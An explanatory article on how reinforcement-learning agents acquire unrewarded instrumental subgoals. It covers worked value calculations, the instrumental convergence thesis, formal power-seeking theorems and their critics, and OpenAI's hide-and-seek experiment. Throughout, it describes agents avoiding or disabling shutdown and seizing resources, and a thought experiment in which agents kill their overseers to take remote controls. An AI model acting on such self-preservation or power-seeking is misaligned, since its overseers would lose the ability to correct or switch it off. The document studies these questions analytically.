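# Emergent instrumental subgoals in game-playing and embodied reinforcement-learning agents

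## What an instrumental subgoal is and what would show one

An instrumental subgoal is a state or an object that an agent pursues because it helps to reach something else. A chess player, for example, fights for the centre of the board because controlling it helps to win. In artificial intelligence the idea comes up most often with reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error in which actions followed by more reward become more likely. Designers often make the reward depend only on the result of a game or task and not on the steps taken to reach it. This outcome training often produces steps that nobody rewarded. Simulated players of hide-and-seek have learned to lock boxes so that their opponents cannot move them. Other agents have learned to drive rivals off a shared resource, or to disable a switch that would have turned them off.

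Such cases are of interest partly because Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Their arguments concern agents that reason well, but an RL agent in a small simulated world can come to pursue a means without reasoning at all, simply because training reinforces actions that lead to reward.

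### How a key comes to be worth something

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action at each time step. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for turning observations into actions. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) say the agent's sole objective is to maximize total reward over the long run, so an action can be right even if it brings no immediate reward.

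A later chapter of the same book, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, makes "total" precise. The return, G, is the sum of future rewards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the next action, R₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

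An agent is in a corridor with a key on one square and a locked door two squares further on. Opening the door with the key gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Every other action, including picking up the key, gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent has the key and is two steps from the door, it gets 0 for each of its two moves and 10 for its third action, opening the door. Its return is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. This is the value of its state, the return it can expect from there on.

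One action earlier, the agent stands on the key's square with empty hands. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0 and leads to the state worth 8.1, so the action is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. If the agent walks on towards the door instead, the best it can then do is turn round and fetch the key, which takes two extra steps and reduces the value to 7.29 × 0.9² = 5.90. An agent that takes the action with the higher value therefore picks up the key, though nobody attached a reward to doing so. These calculations follow the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the state that follows.

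A learning agent does not start with these figures. It has to estimate them, and *Temporal-Difference Learning*, also from Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the simplest rule for doing so one step at a time:

V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

V(S) is the current estimate for the state the agent has just left, S′ is the state it has reached, and α sets how far the estimate moves with each update. If α is 0.5, all estimates start at zero, and the agent happens to complete the right sequence several times, the estimates after each run are as follows.

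| State | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the door, holding the key | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.38 | 10 |
| One step away, holding the key | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 6.19 | 9 |
| Two steps away, holding the key | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 2.53 | 8.1 |
| On the key's square, empty-handed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 7.29 |

On the first run, only the value estimate for the square at the door rises. On the second run, part of that gain passes to the square before it, and on the fourth, some reaches the state just before the agent picks up the key. Sutton and Barto also describe the Monte Carlo method, which waits until the run ends and then moves every estimate towards the return that followed. With the same α, this method would raise the estimate for the empty-handed state from 0 to 3.65 after one run. Both methods settle on the same values here.

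Some learning methods keep no such estimates. Evolutionary methods run many fixed policies, keep those that collect the most reward, vary them at random and repeat. In this corridor they would also produce agents that fetch the key, but those agents need not contain a number for the key's value. So when an agent reliably goes for a means, an observer can conclude that doing so led to more reward during training. The behavior alone doesn't show how the agent represents the key, or whether it represents the key as a means to anything.

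Whether getting the key is a subgoal can depend on the discount factor, which the designers choose. Suppose the key's square also holds a prize worth 5, and taking the prize ends the run. At γ = 0.9, the key is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so the agent takes the key. At γ = 0.5, the key is worth 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25, so the agent takes the prize and getting the key is no longer a subgoal, even though the corridor and the rewards are the same.

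### Terminal, instrumental and convergent goals

A terminal goal, which Bostrom calls a "final" goal, is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Sutton and Barto make a similar distinction in RL when they call rewards primary and values secondary, since a value is only a prediction of reward and an agent estimates it in order to collect more reward. It is fair to describe the task by calling the reward the agent's terminal goal and everything with a high value instrumental. But the policy that training produces may not pursue the reward in new situations.

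The key in the corridor is instrumental, but it helps only an agent that gains from opening that door. Omohundro argued that some subgoals help with many different goals. Most goals need physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes, so a rational system will develop subgoals to do with resources whatever its final goal is. Because such subgoals appear in so many systems, Omohundro calls them "drives", and defines them as "tendencies which will be acted upon unless something explicitly contradicts them". One example is a chess robot whose utility function (its numerical scoring of outcomes) rewards only winning games against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot acquires the subgoal of preventing anyone from unplugging it. It also acquires the subgoal of getting money, which would buy chess books and tutors. Omohundro sorts the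 drives into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some subgoals, called convergent instrumental goals, make an agent more likely to succeed across many different final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

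The thesis thus covers a range of goals and a range of situations, and Bostrom discusses the limits on the situations. An agent that can't easily gather resources or turn them into something useful may find that gathering more isn't worth the effort. The same can be true of knowledge. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Self-preservation is an instrumental subgoal only if the final goal extends some way into the future, which in RL depends partly on the discount factor.

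The range of goals that an instrumental subgoal serves also has limits, and small RL tasks can fall outside it. Designers commonly give a maze-running agent a reward of −1 for every step until it escapes, to make it hurry. Suppose the maze also contains an off switch that ends the run. In the textbook's formalism, every reward after a run ends is zero, so pressing the switch stops the losses, and an agent closer to the switch than to the exit does best by turning itself off. If the agent instead gets +1 for escaping and nothing otherwise, it does best by avoiding the switch. Whether staying in operation helps the agent therefore depends on which of these two ordinary ways of rewarding escape the designer chooses.

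### Two senses of "drive"

Bostrom liked the brevity of Omohundro's word "drive" but thought it misleading, because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower can sometimes resist. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with most other plans, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. They file because they work out each year that they had better, and they would stop if the tax office abolished the form.

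"Drive" can refer to a means that an agent works out afresh whenever it is useful, and which therefore recurs across many goals. It can also refer, closer to everyday usage, to a learned pursuit that continues after the means has stopped being useful. The two lead to different behaviour if someone unlocks the door in the corridor after training. From the key's square, walking straight on is now worth 8.1, while stopping for the key is still worth 7.29, so the detour reduces the value by 0.81. An agent that plans with a correct model of the corridor recalculates and walks past the key. An agent that relies on stored values still has 7.29 for taking the key and 5.90 for walking on, so it takes the key. If it continues learning and sometimes tries walking on, it will correct those values. If the experimenters have frozen its learning, as they usually do when testing a trained agent, it will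 stop for the key every time.

Psychologists call this the contrast between goal-directed action and habit. In 1982, Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, some for 100 rewarded presses and others for 500. Adams then put them off the pellets with an injection that caused nausea. Afterwards, the rats trained for 100 presses pressed much less, while those trained for 500 pressed about as much as before.

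An agent that fits Omohundro's and Bostrom's theory perfectly would seek the same means under many different goals and drop it once it stopped helping. An agent that keeps seeking it after that is doing something the theory does not predict. This may be no less troublesome in practice, because removing the incentive will not remove the behaviour. Reports of "emergent drives" often leave unclear whether the agent would stop seeking the means once it no longer helped.

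### Four questions to put to every case

If the designers rewarded a means directly, the agent's pursuit of it is weak evidence of an instrumental subgoal, because the agent was trained to pursue it. Sutton and Barto warn against such rewards. They argue that a chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces or holding the centre, because otherwise it might find a way to take pieces even at the cost of the game. If the designers did not reward the means, it could be an instrumental subgoal, but showing that it is one takes further evidence.

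A reward can attach to a means indirectly. In Sutton and Barto's example, a can-collecting robot has a battery that is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, recharging earns 0, and running flat incurs a penalty of 3 because somebody has to rescue the robot. That penalty is why the robot learns to recharge, even though the behaviour looks like a small case of self-preservation. Without the penalty, the robot would do better to keep searching, because rescue also restores a full battery after one step without cans, and searching offers the chance of a can first. Designers can also build a means into an agent without changing the reward, by giving it a starting policy or starting value estimates that already favour that means. The textbook recommends putting such prior knowledge there.

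*Could the agent do the task well without the means?* In the corridor, it could not do so without the key, so fetching the key shows only that training worked. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, calls this hypothetical necessity, a term borrowed from Aristotle. When an agent pursues an end imposed by its designers for long enough in a particular environment, certain enabling conditions become required. The end and the environment determine those conditions, and any agent that succeeds will meet them.

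If we add an unlocked side door, six steps from the key's square, that also gives a reward of 10, going there is worth 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31, compared with 7.29 for fetching the key. The key is now optional but advantageous, and an agent that fetches it has found an advantage it could have missed. This kind of case comes closest to Bostrom's wording, in which the means raises the chances of success. Agents may also adopt a means that gives no advantage. Fourie allows for behaviour that resembles an instrumental goal but comes from chance-like intersections of training regime, inputs and deployment, and that the end itself does not require. To tell whether a means is advantageous or accidental, experimenters need to know how well agents score without it and whether separate training runs produce it again.

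Convergence is a claim about many goals, so one agent with one reward cannot establish it. Showing it requires checking whether agents with other rewards use the same means in the same world. *Toy model*, an online post that illustrates Omohundro's drives, describes such a comparison as a thought experiment. Two weak agents of type A share a world with stronger agents of type B. One A holds a remote control that can switch off any B, and the other holds one that can rewrite any B's goals. The world also contains winged shoes, which give speed, and a crystal ball, which predicts what others will do. Each B has a different goal. The original B gets a reward for every box it pushes onto a marked square, another has the opposite goal, a third aims to have exactly one box there, and the fourth aims to keep the As safe.

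With a single B in the world, *Toy model* finds the case for convergence "only mildly supportive", since what each B would do depends heavily on the details. With all four present and the As liable to press buttons at random, the first three would try to kill both As and take the remotes. Even the protector would kill one A to get a remote and neutralize the other Bs. The post concludes that convergence is stronger in richer, more competitive worlds. Nobody trained these agents, so the result is an argument about which actions would serve their goals. It also concerns a world designed to contain shoes, a crystal ball and remote controls, all of them useful for nearly anything.

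A yes to this question therefore shows convergence only within one world and across the rewards tested, while a no shows that the means is specific to its task, as the key is. The rewards must also differ in substance. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that reward numbers get their meaning only from the preferences they express. For example, raising the reward for the door from 10 to 20 changes every value in the corridor but not the goal.

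One test is whether an agent keeps pursuing a means after it has stopped helping. This distinguishes the two senses of "drive", and it is similar to the test that Adams gave the rats. Abel and Ho treat flexible combination with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, since an agent with a goal changes what it does when it learns that the world has changed. An agent that drops the means at once was pursuing it only because it was useful. If the agent carries on, as some maze agents do when they collect surplus keys, the pursuit no longer depends on its original purpose.

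Whether an agent shows an instrumental subgoal can depend on how long it trained, even if its design and reward stay the same. In the simulations of *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (2024), agents practised reaching one exit of a maze for 40,000 to 320,000 steps before the researchers switched the goal to the other exit. Agents that had practised less were less habitual straight after the switch.

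Behaviour can also look persistent because the test is flawed. In several studies, many participants kept pressing a key for food they had just eaten their fill of, and some researchers concluded that they had formed a habit after a single day's practice. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the food still appealed to participants because they could want it for later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money instead of food so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most participants adjusted their behaviour, and three days of training produced no more habit than one. Those who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

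The same mistakes are easy to make with artificial agents. A spare key is still useful if another locked door may appear later in the run. An agent that cannot observe that the door is open has no reason to change its behaviour. An agent that has never encountered an open door may be unable to act competently in that situation, which should also show in the rest of its behaviour. Persistence counts as a drive only when the agent can detect the change, loses return by ignoring it, and is otherwise still competent.

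## What the power-seeking theorems predict for such agents

Showing by experiment that a means is convergent requires training many agents with different rewards in the same world, which is laborious. Several researchers have used proofs instead. They fix a world, vary the rewards, and work out for how many of those rewards a given action is best. Their proofs concern "drive" only in the sense of a means that recurs across many goals.

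### POWER and the symmetry argument

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that an agent has power when it could achieve many different goals. They measure this with a quantity they call POWER, in capitals to mark the formal sense:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, γ is the discount factor, and R is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. V*(s) is the return from s for an agent that acts optimally for R, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for already being in s. The factor in front converts a sum over an infinite future into roughly a reward per step.

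In the following example, adapted from theirs, an agent at START can switch itself off or enter one of two rooms, and it can never return to START.

```
           ┌──>  OFF             can only stay off
START  ────┼──>  L1  <──>  L2    can wait in L1 only
           └──>  R1  <──>  R2    can wait in L1's twin R1, or in R2
```

If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, OFF has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward, because the agent can't leave OFF. R1 has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards, because the agent can stay in R1 or move to R2 and stay there. L1 falls in between, at 0.59 for γ = 0.9, because the agent can't stay in L2 and so collects its reward at most every other step.

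These averages depend on the distribution. If OFF always held the only reward, OFF would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore use a symmetry argument. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of L1 and R1, and those of L2 and R2, makes going right better, because the agent can do on the right whatever it could do on the left. Every reward function that favours left thus has a partner that favours right.

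The reverse does not hold. Suppose R2 is worth 10, L1 is worth 8 and everything else is worth 0. At γ = 0.9, the agent goes right and waits in R2. After the swap, L2 is worth 10 and R1 is worth 8, and the agent still goes right, because on the left it could collect the 10 only every other step. "Most" in the theorem means that, among all the ways to shuffle any reward function's values among the states, at least as many favour right as favour left.

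Few worlds contain such an exact copy of one region inside another. For other worlds, Turner and colleagues prove a result about agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. For most reward functions, these agents do not settle in any given state if they could settle in others. An agent that enters an off state cannot leave it, so these agents tend to avoid entering it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who turns towards a nearby ghost dies, while one who turns away can still reach thousands of other final states. If we keep the game's rules but replace its scoring with an arbitrary reward function, turning away is still best for most such functions.

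An action that leads to more POWER is not always the best one for most rewards. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of random rewards.

They also note that some shuffled versions of a reward may be more likely than others to occur in practice. The maze with a reward of −1 per step shows how much this can matter. Suppose it has 20 states, the exit and the off state are worth 0, the other 18 are worth −1, and the agent can reach and wait on every square. There are 190 ways to place the two zeros. In 171 of them, or 90 per cent, the off state is worth −1 and a patient agent does best to avoid it. But the designer's reward makes the off state worth 0, so it is among the other 19 and does not favour staying on.

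### Agents that do not act optimally

Learned policies are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument doesn't require optimality. It requires only a decision rule that is retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a larger one, so that whenever the rule picks from the small set, we can reshuffle its settings to make it pick from the larger set instead. In their simplest example, a Pac-Man player can run into a ghost and die, or turn away and end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes.

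| Ghost (death) | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Staying alive is best in four of the six assignments of numbers to outcomes. An agent that always chose the lowest number would also stay alive in four of the six, and one that chose an outcome at random would survive two times in three. The tendency to survive has little to do with how well the agent pursues its score. It arises because two of the outcomes, the fruits, leave the agent alive and only one, the ghost, kills it. The theorem does not apply to an agent that runs into the ghost whatever the numbers are, because that agent is not retargetable.

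Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game with sparse rewards. The player starts in a room that contains a key, while other rooms contain swords, torches and amulets. Suppose the reward at the end of a run depends on which items the player is holding, and the designer sets each item's value. An agent that reliably finds the best result may stay in the first room because the key is worth the most. Swapping the key's value with that of the sword, the torch or the amulet would then make the agent leave. So for every assignment of values that makes the agent stay, at least three make it leave.

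A learning algorithm has to find those other rooms first. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so it never encounters the reward for a sword, and no choice of rewards will make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm built for such games, could probably learn to leave. Turner and Tadepalli reached these conclusions by argument, without training any agents. If they are right, two agents with the same world and reward can differ in whether they acquire a subgoal because one algorithm explores better.

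### A trained agent in unfamiliar surroundings

Training shapes an agent's goal, so the goal is not a random draw from all possible reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by defining the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Nothing that happened in training distinguishes the members of this set, so an agent may learn one that its designers did not intend. In the game CoinRun, for example, agents learned to head for the end of the level instead of the coin.

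In the theorem, the agent is in a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, and the others lead to more unvisited states. The rewards of unvisited states had no influence on training, so swapping them among those states still gives a training-compatible goal.

Suppose three unvisited rooms lie one step away and the agent can wait in any of them. At γ = 0.9, waiting in a room forever is worth ten times its reward, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Suppose one training-compatible goal gives 50 to shutdown and 4, 2 and 1 to the rooms. The best room is then worth 40, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the 50 with the 4, the first room is worth 500 and shutdown is worth 4, so the agent stays on. If we instead swap the 50 with the 2 or the 1, the agent stays on and waits in the second or third room.

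Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on, and no two such goals share a counterpart, so at least 3/4 of the goals favour staying on. With these numbers the share is exactly 3/4, because only six of the 24 ways to distribute them assign the 50 to shutdown. If the 4 were a 6, the agent would stay on in all 24 cases. With n such places, the share is at least n/(n + 1), or 9/10 when n = 9.

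A place counts towards n only if the agent can return to it repeatedly and the discounted number of visits is greater than 1. At γ = 0.9, a room where the agent can wait counts if it is at most 22 steps away. At γ = 0.5, the room has to be one step away.

The theorem rests on a long list of assumptions, some of which Krakovna and Kramar put into the set-up and some of which they list as simplifications:

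- The agent learns a goal in training, and this goal is equivalent to a reward function over states.
- The goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set, in which every member is equally likely.
- The agent acts optimally for that goal, including in the new state.
- The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent can tell which state it is in.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high enough for at least one place to count towards n, and the agent can reach that place with certainty.
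- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training.
- The shutdown state is also new to the agent, the shutdown action always works, and the agent collects the reward for it once.

Experiments with small agents often violate several of these assumptions. Some use negative rewards, such as −1 per step. An agent may have already pressed an off switch in training and seen its effect. If experimenters change one object in a familiar maze, the agent has already visited nearly every square it can reach. The random choice of goal is the hardest assumption to accept, because it gives unfamiliar places rewards unrelated to those of familiar ones, whereas a neural network usually responds similarly to places that look similar.

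A small change in the environment can reverse the result. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* that if every policy within some margin of the best possible return shuts down in fewer than N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment every policy within half that margin shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps. The exception is a policy that "plays dead" by going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but has a way out. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, and the agent may then never shut down.

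### Maps of POWER

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER with Simon Suo's help for every cell of several gridworlds, small grids of square cells where an agent moves one cell at a time. In a 3×3 grid, POWER is highest in the centre. An agent there has five choices, including staying put, and is at most two steps from any other cell. An agent in a corner has three choices and is four steps from the opposite corner. If only the next reward matters, POWER is 5/6 in the centre and 3/4 in a corner, the averages of the highest of five and the highest of three random numbers.

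In a maze, which cells have high POWER depends on the discount factor. When it is low, POWER is about equally high at every junction, lower in the corridors and lowest at the dead ends. When it is high, a cell's position in the maze as a whole matters more. Harris compares two junctions with four choices each. The far corner is at least ten steps from one of them, while no cell is more than seven steps from the other. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both, but a far-sighted agent has more at the more central one. As Harris raised the discount factor from 0.01 to 0.99, high POWER became concentrated in fewer and more central cells. An irregular grid of 220 cells showed the same shift from local to long-distance effects.

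This concentration is relative, since Harris scaled the colours in each frame of the sweep to that frame's lowest and highest values. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can step back and forth between two states, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the POWER of neighbouring cells differs by at most 0.01. A far-sighted agent in the wrong part of an open grid loses little, because it can walk to the middle later. It can lose much more by taking a step it cannot undo, such as switching itself off.

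Harris calculated the project's maps, including those for two agents, without having any agent learn a task. For each map, Harris drew reward functions at random, computed an optimal policy for each function with a standard algorithm, and averaged the values. Harris calls the project's results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis", but the maps show which cells would be useful to an agent whose goal is not yet settled. An agent trained on one task has no such uncertainty. If trained to reach a corner, it would go there and stay, passing through the centre only if the centre lay on the way.

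### How much the counting shows

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more general version of the argument that needs no discount factor or step-by-step rewards. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of several final outcomes, and it maximizes its expected utility over those outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is just as likely as the same utilities in a different order. One position gives more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and more.

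An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra possibilities extend its range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, it is almost certain to choose that position and would take a small risk to reach it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that a simple proof can still be informative, since this one shows that agents would make sacrifices to gain power and applies to survival, information and resources alike.

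Survival fits the definition if an agent that stays on can produce the results of being off by doing nothing. The maze agent that loses 1 per step cannot do this, because it also loses 1 for each step it stands still. Tarsney acknowledges that the case of survival involves some idealization, which does not hold for this agent.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with everything except one outcome, with utilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0, gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent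 that cares about only one outcome, with utilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0, gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

Tarsney argues that this limit matters less when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Few agents in the real world have that chance, but an agent alone in a small gridworld may come close. Tarsney expects the theory to predict less where many parties compete and seeking power has downsides, whereas *Toy model* reaches the opposite conclusion about competitive worlds.

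In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, that certain means would help with many goals and that many agents would pursue those means. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad's main target is a stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Three of the paper's objections concern Turner and colleagues' proofs.

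One objection is that the proofs address the wrong premise. They suggest that agents would resist shutdown, which matters mostly once an agent is already pursuing something catastrophic, but they do not show that it would do so. This is a fair criticism of the wider argument, and Turner and colleagues themselves present the step from keeping options open to accumulating resources as a conjecture. However, it does not undermine the narrower claim about resisting shutdown and keeping options open, and that is the claim that can be tested in small simulated worlds.

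Another objection is that the danger would be easy to remove. Designers could replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad concludes that either designers have a simple solution or counting options is a poor guide to what agents do. Turner and Tadepalli's treatment of Montezuma's Revenge suggests a reply. In their treatment, the reward depends on the items the player holds, so a thousand screens with the same items count as one option. Similarly, if the agent does nothing in Dreamland but count sheep, and its reward doesn't depend on which sheep it counts, Dreamland offers no more options than the off state. But this reply makes the prediction depend on knowing which features matter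 to the agent's goal.

Thorstad's most damaging objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. It is mathematically possible for someone who helps an old lady across the street to have had a robber's values, but that does not mean it could easily have happened. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of reshuffled values that favour crime without making crime more likely. The best reply is Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which reshuffles only the rewards that training left undetermined. This reply succeeds to the extent that training does leave them undetermined. If agents extend what they have learned to new places in a regular way, most of the goals the theorem counts could never arise.

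### Predictions that an experiment could check

The most direct test would be to keep a world fixed, shuffle one set of reward numbers among its states, train a new agent on each version and count how many keep their options open. In a world with an off state and three rooms to wait in, at least 3/4 of patient, well-trained agents should stay on. That share should rise as the experimenters add rooms and fall if they replace the off state with a Dreamland whose states carry different rewards. If agents avoided a large Dreamland as consistently as a single off state, the number of options could not explain their behavior.

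Lowering the discount factor should weaken the tendency to avoid shutdown when the alternatives to shutdown are many steps away. An algorithm that explores too little to find those alternatives should also weaken it, even with the same world and rewards. Harris suggests recording the POWER of each state along an agent's path. POWER should rise while the agent heads for a central junction and fall once the agent commits to its target.

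For trained agents in unfamiliar surroundings, n/(n + 1) is a share of possible goals, so one agent avoiding shutdown is little evidence about that share. To test the prediction, experimenters would have to train many agents separately on the same task, then place each in the same new region with a shutdown action and, say, three rooms. If far fewer than three quarters avoided shutdown, at least one of the theorem's assumptions would be false for those agents, and the first to suspect would be the assumption that goals are chosen at random.

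## Hide-and-seek: shelters, ramps and locked boxes

The power-seeking theorems consider many rewards at once, but the best-known experiment on unrewarded steps began with a single simple reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI describe agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable objects. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and later to lock away the ramps that seekers used to climb into those shelters.

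### The rules and the reward

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with two ramps, three to nine boxes (some long enough to serve as walls), and immovable rooms and walls whose layout changes from game to game. The agents are round bodies in a physics simulator. Each can move along the floor, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it and move it, and lock an object in place. Nobody can move a locked object, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. An agent's policy receives the positions and speeds of whatever the agent can see in front of it, and the agent's distance from nearby obstacles.

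At each step, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. An agent that strays too far outside the play area gets −10, which for a hider cancels the benefit of being hidden rather than seen for five steps.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 (40 per cent), the seekers cannot move and neither team gets any reward. The hiders' score therefore comes from the other 144 steps and lies between −144 and +144, apart from penalties for leaving the play area.

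Under these rules, a hider who drags a box into a doorway at step 20 loses no reward, even if a seeker is looking straight at the hider. At step 120, doing the same thing lowers the team's reward by 2 points for every step on which it exposes a team that would otherwise be hidden. Locking an object early takes only time, although 96 steps may not be enough for everything useful the hiders could do.

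The discount factor of 0.998 also favours preparation. Measured from the first step, staying hidden for all 144 rewarded steps gives a discounted return of 0.998⁹⁶ + 0.998⁹⁷ + … + 0.998²³⁹, or about 103. With a factor of 0.9, the return would be about 0.0004, and a hider would have almost no reason at the start of a game to prepare for those steps.

### Six stages

The agents began with random policies and trained by self-play, against copies of themselves. Over hundreds of millions of games, they went through six stages.

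| Stage | What the agents learned | Games so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into shelters | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters | 380 million |
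| 6 | Hiders lock every box they are not using | 458 million |

The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* and amounts to about 110 billion steps of play. The other figures are approximate and come from Baker and colleagues.

They describe this sequence as an autocurriculum, a series of new challenges that competing learners create for one another. Joel Leibo of DeepMind and three colleagues had published a manifesto on the idea earlier in 2019. They wrote that innovations arise when something pushes a system out of a stable state and old strategies stop working.

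The process can make a useless action valuable without changing the reward function. Suppose that a finished shelter keeps the hiders out of sight for all 144 scored steps because no seeker knows how to get in. Locking the ramps would add nothing to their score of 144. Now suppose that seekers learn to use a ramp, climb in after 44 scored steps and keep the hiders in view for the remaining 100. The hiders' score drops to 44 − 100 = −56. If locking the ramps beforehand brings it back to 144, locking them is now worth 200 points, even though only the seekers' policy has changed.

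The hiders took only about 10 million games to respond to the ramps, probably because they already knew how to carry and lock things. The seekers then needed another 270 million to find a way around the locked ramps, which still stood at the edge of the arena, where seekers could climb them. Seekers learned to bring a box to a ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers named box surfing. This is impossible on a real floor, but it works in the simulator because an agent's movement action applies a force to its body even when the agent is off the ground, and a box in its grip moves with it.

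The researchers had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing surprised them. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the spare boxes before the seekers could reach them. The hiders had then locked every object a seeker might use, including many they did not need themselves.

### Rewards and affordances

OpenAI stressed in its announcement that there were "no explicit incentives for agents to interact with objects". This is correct as a description of the reward. Agents earn nothing for locking a ramp, and a hider that locks everything and then stands in the open loses as many points as one that locked nothing.

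*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) is a looser replication that lacks this feature. Its agents could fly, doors and windows replaced the ramps, and hiders were rewarded for each opening they blocked with a box. The hiders also trained on four levels of increasing difficulty. They learned to seal themselves in after about 2.3 million steps, while hiders trained without these levels had learned only to run away after 3.3 million. Kamal and colleagues compare their 2.3 million steps with 25 million in the original experiment, but the original figure counts games of 240 steps each, so the right comparison is with about 6 billion steps. Rewarding hiders for blocking openings may explain part of this gap, and it also makes the result weak evidence of an instrumental subgoal.

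Baker and colleagues made locking a powerful action, though they did not reward hiders for it. Locking takes one step, and the other team cannot undo it. If seekers could unlock a ramp as easily as hiders lock it, locking would delay them only briefly and the hiders would need some other defence. With a smaller change to the rule, which gave each agent its own lock that even its teammates could not open, the agents needed far more training. Changing the minimum number of long boxes had a similarly large effect.

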